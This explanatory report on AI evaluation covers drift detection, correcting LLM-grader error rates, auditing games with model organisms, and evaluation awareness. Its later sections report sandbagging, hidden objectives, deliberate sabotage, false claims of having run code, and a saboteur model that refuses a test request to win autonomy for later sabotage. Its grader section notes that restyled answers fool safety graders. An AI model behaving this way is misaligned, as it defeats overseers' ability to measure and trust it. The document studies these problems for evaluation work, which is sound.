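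Other harnesses would produce still more quantities. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), three agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, all at maximum effort, had different average scores on ARC-AGI-3. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and twice revise their own harnesses for five of the games. Scores across 27 such attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. Different models wrote and used these harnesses, so the range reflects the models' abilities as well as the harness designs.

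### Variation and drift in hosted models

Two runs with identical records will rarely give exactly the same score. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. One reason it gives is that providers process several users' requests together in batches.

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. In the number format that many programs use, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Batch size can change the order in which a server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

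In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

This chance variation makes drift hard to notice. A provider may train a hosted model further, give it new standing instructions or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), all without changing the model's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting these changes as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, one that should raise few false alarms, miss few changes and cost little.

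A cheap way to detect changes to a model behind an API is to request a single token at regular intervals and compare the probabilities the model gave to the candidates. These can shift even when the chosen token stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of this kind on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints (about 15%). When they asked providers about these changes, two replied that they could not share details. One of the two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

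Such a check can show that a model has probably changed, but not whether it has become better or worse at the evaluator's tasks. To find that out, the evaluator has to repeat some of those tasks.

### A control chart with numbers

Factories monitor their processes with control charts. Someone repeats the same measurement at regular intervals, plots the results and investigates when one falls outside limits calculated from a stable period. An evaluator can do the same with a fixed set of tasks.

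Suppose an evaluator picks 100 coding items, gives a hosted model three attempts at each and records the average score. Ten runs in a stable period give 68, 71, 70, 73, 67, 72, 69, 70, 68 and 72%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 2 points. This spread is realistic because a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 items, and averaging three attempts reduces it to 1.9. Control limits are usually three standard deviations from the mean, which here means 64% and 76%.

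These limits catch large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If the model's true score drops to 66%, each weekly result has only a 16% chance of falling below 64%, so the evaluator would wait about six weeks on average. A cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls, is usually faster. To catch a drop from 70% to 66%, the evaluator takes the midpoint, 68, and calculates each week

new sum = previous sum + 68 − score,

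replacing any negative result with 0. The evaluator investigates when the sum exceeds 5.

| Week | Score | Within 64–76%? | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 69% | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 72% | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 67% | yes | 1 |
| 5 | 65% | yes | 4 |
| 6 | 66% | yes | 6 |

No score crosses the control limits, but the cumulative sum passes 5 in week 6. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the change probably happened after that week's check, and the evaluator should review the results since then.

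The cause may still be in the evaluator's own set-up, so they should first compare the configuration records from weeks 3 and 4. If the records match, the evaluator can run the same items on an open model on their own computer. If that model's score has also dropped, the fault is probably in the harness or the sandbox. If it hasn't, the hosted endpoint is the more likely cause.

The right limits depend on how many checks the evaluator makes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting them as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change. With limits at three standard deviations and normally distributed results, about 1 check in 370 gives a false alarm. One chart checked weekly would average one false alarm in about seven years, while hourly checks on 189 endpoints would give about a dozen a day. It makes sense, then, that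 the researchers who monitored those endpoints set their alarm at 12 standard deviations. The 1 in 370 rate also assumes the evaluator knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. With only ten baseline runs, the rate is closer to 1 in 50, so the evaluator should collect more runs before relying on the limits.

The baseline should stay fixed once it is good enough. If the evaluator recalculates it from recent weeks, a slow decline will pull the limits down with it and may never raise an alarm. The check items should also differ from those used for published scores, because a weekly check sends every item to the provider more than 150 times a year. Once the evaluator confirms that the hosted model has changed, the old baseline no longer applies. The changed model needs its own entry in the configuration record and a new chart, even if the provider still uses the old name.

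## Language models as graders

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a chatbot's reply would help someone build a weapon. People can judge that, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a language model instead. They give the model each answer with a rubric (written marking criteria), and it returns a verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless". Some graders are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, while others are smaller models trained only for grading.

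A language model that grades responses for harm learned to recognise harm from examples, so nobody can predict its mistakes from its code. Evaluators have to measure its errors, as a laboratory measures those of a thermometer.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction

A grader that checks for harmful answers can miss a harmful one or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. An evaluator can estimate both by having people label a set of answers and comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts.

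The flags in an evaluation are a mixture of detected harm and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

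Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85 = 1.2%.

Of 10,000 answers, about 118 are harmful, and the grader flags 106 of them. It also flags 494, or 5%, of the 9,882 harmless answers. More than four in five of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though both error rates seem low.

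This grader's raw rate of harm is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when the true rate is above one third, because missed harms then outnumber false alarms.

The share of flags that are right, 18% here, depends on how common harm is. If 10% of another model's answers were harmful, 67% of the same grader's flags would be right, so multiplying that model's observed rate by 18% would give too low an estimate. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the rate of harm in this way, though they can change for other reasons.

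### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Evaluators know a grader's error rates only approximately, and small changes in specificity have a large effect when harm is rare. The table holds the observed rate at 6%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.1% |

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Let p be the observed rate among n answers, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. If people labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers to estimate s and c, the standard error of t is approximately

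√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1).

With 10,000 graded answers, 500 labelled harmless answers and 100 labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.5%. Uncertainty in specificity accounts for 94% of the variance, so grading more answers would hardly narrow the interval.

The evaluator could have used those 600 labels better. If people had labelled 600 randomly chosen answers without the grader, the standard error would have been 0.4 points. It would have been better still for people to check all 600 flagged answers, find the 106 that are truly harmful, and divide by the grader's sensitivity to estimate the total (106 / 0.90 = 118). If the sensitivity is estimated from 100 other harmful answers, the standard error is only about 0.1 points. But this estimate depends heavily on the sensitivity.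 If the sensitivity were really 0.60, the true number would be 177.

Correction is most useful when harmful and harmless answers are both common. Lee and colleagues show that when a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, correction can beat purely human labelling only if both exceed about 0.85. Even at 0.95, human labelling is better when the true rate is below about 6%. They also tested seven recent graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for correction to beat human labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

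These calculations treat human labels as correct. If people wrongly mark 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the rate of harmful answers they find in a random sample will be about 2.2% when the true rate is 1.2%. For rare harms, a second person should therefore check every answer that the first marks as harmful.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the grader's verdicts on all the answers with human labels on a random sample of them. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity:

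estimate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate on the sample).

Suppose the grader flags 6.0% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 of them, it flags 32 (6.4%) and people find 8 harmful (1.6%). To estimate the share of harmful answers in the full set, the evaluator adds the difference between the human and grader rates in the sample to the grader's rate on the full set: 6.0% + (1.6% − 6.4%) = 1.2%.

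The basic method can do worse than ignoring the grader. In this example, its many false alarms make the standard error about 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 for the 500 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.17, which gives an estimate of 1.6% + 0.17 × (6.0% − 6.4%) = 1.5%. At that weight, the grader adds about as much information as 17% more human labels would. If half the answers were harmful, using the same grader could give as much information as having up to 3.6 times as many human labels.

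The labelled sample has to resemble the answers under evaluation. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true rate of 50% and labelled sets with rates from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased as the gap between the two rates grew, while the correction formula stayed accurate. The simulation kept the grader's error rates the same in both sets, which the formula assumes.

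### How well graders agree with people

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four graders built to detect harmful answers. They used 100 answers, half of them harmful according to the majority of three people. Another language model then rewrote the answers in different styles, without changing their content. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The graders were less consistent when the answers read like stories:

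| Grader | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With 50 harmful answers, each one changes the rate by 0.02, so the changes for LLaMA Guard 3 may be due to chance. The drop for HarmBench is 12 answers. If 30% of a model's answers were harmful, the HarmBench grader would flag 42% of all its answers in the original style and 29% if they were written as stories. A developer could therefore make a model look much safer by changing how it writes. Bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved all four graders' accuracy.

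*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for graders judging four models' answers to harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and others used attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and, for the main comparison, balanced harmful and harmless answers so that guessing would score 50%. Three of the graders had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

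These figures exaggerate how badly a grader would do on an ordinary mix of answers. People labelled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. For the same reason, the study can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harm. Its flags were unreliable, since people judged only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, to be harmful. The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently by mistake.

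False alarms are especially misleading when an attack gets many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count it as successful if the grader flags any answer. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

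*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that general-purpose models used as graders were good at recognising refusals but overrated answers that were irrelevant, repeated the request or promised instructions without giving any. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit violence. That study compared graders with one another rather than with human labels, so when they disagreed it could show that at least one was wrong, but not which one.

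### Whether error rates carry over to another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and use them for every later model. The correction formula allows this if the rates stay the same, but even a small difference can cause a large error. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 1.2% of the time, but the grader's specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.93 for the second, perhaps because the second model's answers are blunter. The grader flags 8.0% of the second model's answers, and correcting with the first model's error rates gives 3.5%, which makes the second model look about three times as harmful as the first.

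In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, according to each method.

| Subject and grader | True lead | Raw verdicts | Formula with shared error rates | PPI++ with labels for each model |
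|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Gemma 3 was better in biology, but both graders placed it well behind, and the correction with shared error rates increased the error. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion appeared statistically significant. PPI++ correctly placed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead.

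Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each model being graded. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Gemma 4 graded biology answers, J was 0.53 for Qwen's but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's, which shows that a grader's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Because the correction formula divides by J, a low J also magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

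Sharing error rates between models can mislead even when their values of J are similar. In maths, the differences in J between the two models were within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead that didn't exist. An evaluator should therefore have people label some answers from every model in an important comparison. This gives up part of the saving from shared error rates, but without it the error can be as large as it was in biology.

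### A grader from the same family

A model that grades another model from the same company might favour a familiar style or share the other model's misconceptions. Fiedler's experiment includes one such pair, with Gemma 4 grading Gemma 3, and shows no sign of favouritism. Gemma 4's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 too far behind Qwen, by about the same amount as those of the unrelated Mistral Large. But this is only one pair of models on questions with fixed answers, where style has less influence than in open-ended writing.

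To check whether a grader favours models from its own family, an evaluator needs human labels and a second grader from outside that family. Suppose the first grader passes 20% of a related model's wrong answers and 10% of an unrelated model's. If the outside grader shows the same difference, the related model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. If the outside grader passes 10% of both, favouritism is more likely, or a misconception that the first grader shares with the related model.

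Replacing a grader from the same model family with an outside one doesn't guarantee independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each grader on answers that all the others had misjudged. The three graders with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these answers. A majority vote won't remove mistakes that most graders share. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several graders, but also tells evaluators to validate verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample.

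### A grader that its provider updates

Suppose a provider updates the hosted grader in the first example, raising its specificity from 0.95 to 0.97, while the tested model stays the same. The observed rate falls from 6.0% to 4.0%, and an evaluator who looks only at raw rates will conclude that the model has become safer. An evaluator who still corrects with the old specificity will get −1.1%, which is impossible and so at least reveals the problem.

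As Fiedler points out, the evaluator can measure the new error rates without new human labels by running the updated grader on answers that people have already labelled. Comparing the old and new verdicts answer by answer helps distinguish a real change from chance. On 500 harmless answers, the update above would reduce false alarms from 25 to 15. If those counts came from two independent samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if they came from the same 500 answers, and ten verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance is unlikely to be the cause, provided the grader is otherwise consistent.

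This check requires the old verdicts, so evaluators should keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. If the labelled answers all come from older models, evaluators need to add some from the current model, because the updated grader may handle those differently. Evaluators can avoid unannounced updates by choosing a grader with downloadable weights and continuing to use the same copy.

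### How regulators treat learned components

FDA lets medical device makers plan changes to AI software in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. FDA reviews the plan with the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes can still require a new application. FDA first issued the guidance in December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. That version is final and remains in place in 2026.

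In an April 2026 warning letter, FDA told a drug manufacturer that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) notes that this leaves open how much review is enough.

The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, are stricter about the kind of model. (PIC/S is an international association of medicines inspectorates.) In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). Under the draft, large language models should not be used in these applications. In other applications, qualified staff must make sure that the outputs are suitable.

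Annex 22 is still a draft, and its final version may drop this exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and was under revision, with the final version expected by the end of the year. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, and its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models as the first topic. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency is reassessing the ban on such models in critical uses.

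### Which requirements a grader could meet

Neither document applies to AI evaluations, but an evaluator could adopt many of their requirements. The table compares a grader whose weights the evaluator holds with one that a provider hosts.

| Requirement in draft Annex 22 | Grader with fixed weights | Hosted grader |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and acceptance criteria approved before testing | yes | yes |
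| Carefully verified test labels, kept out of development | yes, for the evaluator's own adjustments | yes, but the provider may have seen the answers |
| Static model | yes | only if the provider guarantees a fixed version |
| Same output for the same input | possible with strict control of software and hardware | difficult to ensure |
| Retest or justification after every change | yes | only for changes that the evaluator knows about |
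| Regular checks of performance and input data | yes | yes |
| A record of the features behind each decision | difficult | usually impossible from outside |

A small safety classifier that runs on the evaluator's own computer could therefore meet the draft's main technical conditions, but the draft would still exclude it from critical uses if it is a language model. The draft bases that exclusion on its rules against changing and unpredictable models, so the exclusion makes less sense for a classifier with fixed weights and repeatable yes-or-no outputs.

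A more demanding requirement is that the model grade at least as well as the process it replaces. To apply it, an evaluator also has to measure how well people grade. If a single trained labeller catches 94% of the harmful answers that an expert panel identifies, a model that catches 90% of them does not meet the requirement.

An evaluator using a hosted grader could come closer to these standards with a change plan modelled on the FDA's. The plan might allow new versions of the same grader and small changes to the rubric's wording. The evaluator would test each changed grader on the human-labelled answers and accept it only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above preset limits. The evaluator would then grade the most recent evaluation with the old and new versions to see how much the result changes. The plan would not cover a new definition of harm, because people would first have to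 relabel the answers.

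## Checking safety measurements against models with known properties

People can usually tell whether an answer is harmful by reading it, but they can't tell in the same way whether a model is deceptive or hides an ability. An audit for deception also lacks the answer key that a capability test normally has. If the audit finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell from that result whether the model is honest or the audit missed the deception.

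To check safety measurements, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, such as a habit of flattering users. These models can serve as references in an auditing game. One team prepares several models, some with the property and some without, and a second team judges which have it without being told. The detection rate is the share of models with the property that the second team identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without it that the team wrongly flags. These rates correspond to a grader's sensitivity and one minus its specificity, but they describe the whole audit.

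Training doesn't guarantee that a model has the property, so the first team has to prove it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. Each of their sandbagging models performed normally if the prompt contained a password. The rules required each model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which proved that it still had the ability.

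### Blind audits and their results

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective: to please the reward models that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found it. All four teams looked for the same objective, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors would find a different one.

Taylor and colleagues ran a harder game, mostly with staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The auditors received two sandbagging models and three benign ones, some of which had harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They classified one of the five models correctly. They estimated that each benign model had a more than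 90% chance of being a sandbagger, and the only model they recommended for deployment was a sandbagger.

In a second phase of 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, though the auditors ran out of time to try it on one of them. It also raised some benign models' scores, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The auditors identified the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one benign model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger and finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

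In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it, which made the auditing task easier. A researcher at Anthropic, working with an automated auditing agent, distinguished the three from two benign models within two hours. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging scores over about 2,100 transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

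AuditBench is a larger set, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, and counted a run as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them.

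| Exercise | Models with the property identified | Models without it accused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | one model, by 3 of 4 teams | none included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 22.2% to 51.3% of runs | none included |

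The games with benign models have too few runs to calibrate an audit. One detection in two gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99% for the detection rate, and three in three is compatible with any rate above about 29%. AuditBench has far more runs, but an auditor who reported every possible problem in every model would also score well on it.

Measured false-alarm rates can be very high. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on a model with no implanted quirk. Under two of the prompts, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk in only 49% and 53% of draws. Suppose one model in ten has a property, and an audit flags 60% of the models that have it and 50% of those that don't. A flag then raises the probability that a model has the property from 10% to 12%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, it would rise to 57%.

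Some false alarms may be real findings, because "benign" only means that nobody planted the property. One of Anthropic's benign models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor of other systems. The AuditBench models likewise kept any quirks their base model had.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 independent opportunities to deceive a user, and a detector flags none of the answers. If the model deceives in a share p of such situations and the detector catches every case, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

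p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates.

If tests on planted cases show that the detector catches only 60% of deceptive answers, the model can deceive more often without producing a flag. The 0.99% bound then applies to the flag rate, 0.6p, so the deception rate p can be as high as 0.99% / 0.6 = 1.7%. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 500 trials with no flags. The 60% is also uncertain. If it comes from 30 detections in 50 planted cases, its 95% interval is about 45% to 74%, and a cautious evaluator would divide by 0.45 and report 2.2%.

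A bound of 1.7% is weak for a widely used model, since it allows up to 17,000 deceptive answers in a million such situations. It also covers only situations like those in the trials. For example, in one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Three hundred trials with other users would not reveal this behaviour, however good the detector.

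The detection rate in this calculation must be the rate for single answers. Dividing by AuditBench's 22.2% would be a mistake because that figure is the share of investigations that identify a model's behaviour.

Calibrating a thermometer takes several known temperatures, but most model organisms either have a property or lack it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closer to this kind of calibration by using known doses of harmful training data. He first compared two samples from the same model and, as expected, found no difference. He then trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

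One of the models reasons before it answers by default. With reasoning on, its answers looked unaffected until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as that share rose. An evaluator who tested the model only in its default setting could have reported no change after training on data that was three-quarters harmful. The share describes only the training data, however, and nobody knows how much harmful disposition a given share produces.

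### Whether planted properties are easier to find

All these detection rates come from planted properties, and a property that arises by itself in ordinary training may be harder to find. Planting usually involves brief training on one narrow topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 organisms built this way from seven models and found signs of the topic in their activations. An auditing tool could therefore succeed by detecting recent training on a topic such as cake recipes, which wouldn't help it find a property that arose by itself.

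Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method affects how easily tools can detect a behaviour, even when models show it equally often. They gave small models three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes, using seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read activations still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks acquired as part of a realistic training stage were often among the hardest to find.

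Planting a property in a model can also make that property harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) showed in *How to train your model organism* that planting often damages the model's general abilities. They retrained 80 published model organisms with a gentler method and compared how well auditing tools worked before and after. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely words, improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage had probably made the tool look less effective than it was.

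The size and even the direction of the error therefore depend on the tool and the model organism. Taylor and colleagues expect the same of sandbagging. A model that an opponent has trained to fool auditors may be harder to detect than one that sandbags by accident. The hidden ability of a password-locked model may be easier to elicit than that of a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal.

### Commutability in clinical chemistry

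Medical laboratories have the same problem with the materials they use to check blood tests. A reference material is commutable if a given amount of a substance produces the same response in it as in a routine patient sample (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025, *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*). A material can be commutable for one pair of measurement procedures but not for another.

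Suppose a laboratory analyser measures 10.0 mmol/L of glucose in a patient's blood, and a portable meter reads 10.5. A control solution with the same laboratory value reads 9.5 on the meter. A technician who trusts the control will conclude that the meter reads 5% too low and divide every reading by 0.95. This changes the patient's result to 11.1, roughly doubling the error.

To check for this, laboratories measure the reference material and a range of patient samples with both procedures, then see whether the material's results fit the pattern of the patient results. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* reports this comparison for five portable meters. Of three commercial control materials, one passed on three meters, one on two and one on four. Samples made from whole human blood passed on all five.

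Natural material can be scarce, though. The World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus, a common virus, contains virus grown in tissue culture because enough is hard to get from patients. According to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, laboratories don't routinely assess commutability even though international guidance requires it. Evaluators use model organisms for a similar reason, since they have few confirmed cases of natural deception.

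An equivalent check in AI would compare a quick auditing tool with a slower, trusted method on planted and natural cases. If the tool responds to both in the same way, its detection rate on planted cases is a fair guide to its rate on natural ones. Evaluators would have to repeat the check for each tool and would need at least a few natural cases.

### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found some hidden behaviours by training a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They reasoned that a model that already has the tendency would learn it more readily. They then divided the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all the adjustable parameters.

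For a naturally occurring case, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier, large-scale search had found prompts that produced this behaviour but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, Kane and colleagues' quick method agreed with this slower search, giving a ratio of 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

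The method also worked on planted behaviours, which is the best available reply to the objection. But two natural behaviours are not enough to compare detection rates, and the researchers did not compare the method with other methods in a realistic audit. The planted cases were also a problem, because only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check, fixed in advance, that they clearly showed their planted behaviour.

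Another response is to build better model organisms. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism keeps its general abilities and that its writing and activations still resemble those of the original model. They list 11 earlier studies that used organisms, all of which measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none of which fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

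Evaluators can report a separate detection rate for each way of planting a property and use the lowest to calculate their bounds. If a detector catches 60% of deceptive answers from one kind of model organism and 30% from another, the upper bound on the rate of deceptive answers after 300 trials with no detections is 3.3% rather than 1.7%. Naturally occurring deception could still be harder to detect than either planted kind.

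### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently if the input looks like a test, unlike a steel block, which is equally hard whether or not a machine is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each company scored highest in its family, so later models may score even higher.

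Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined. Counting how often models remark on being tested therefore gives a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

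A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Kaplan's most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, and he cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. But when one of Anthropic's saboteur models was asked to deploy a model without authorisation, it considered whether the request was a test and whether refusing might earn it more autonomy for later sabotage, then refused. Its answer alone would have counted as good behaviour, and only its written reasoning revealed that it was considering sabotage.

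The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the 300 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 trials are then informative, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 4.9%, or to 8.1% with a detector that catches 60% of cases. If the model recognises every trial, the result provides no bound. An evaluator can't calculate this correction from AUROC alone, because AUROC doesn't give the share of trials that a model recognises or the share in which it changes its behaviour.

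A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences.

Detection rates from ordinary model organisms don't account for models that react to being tested, unless someone also trains the organisms to react to tests. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs of that kind as future work. For now, some evaluators may decide that they have no usable measurement. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

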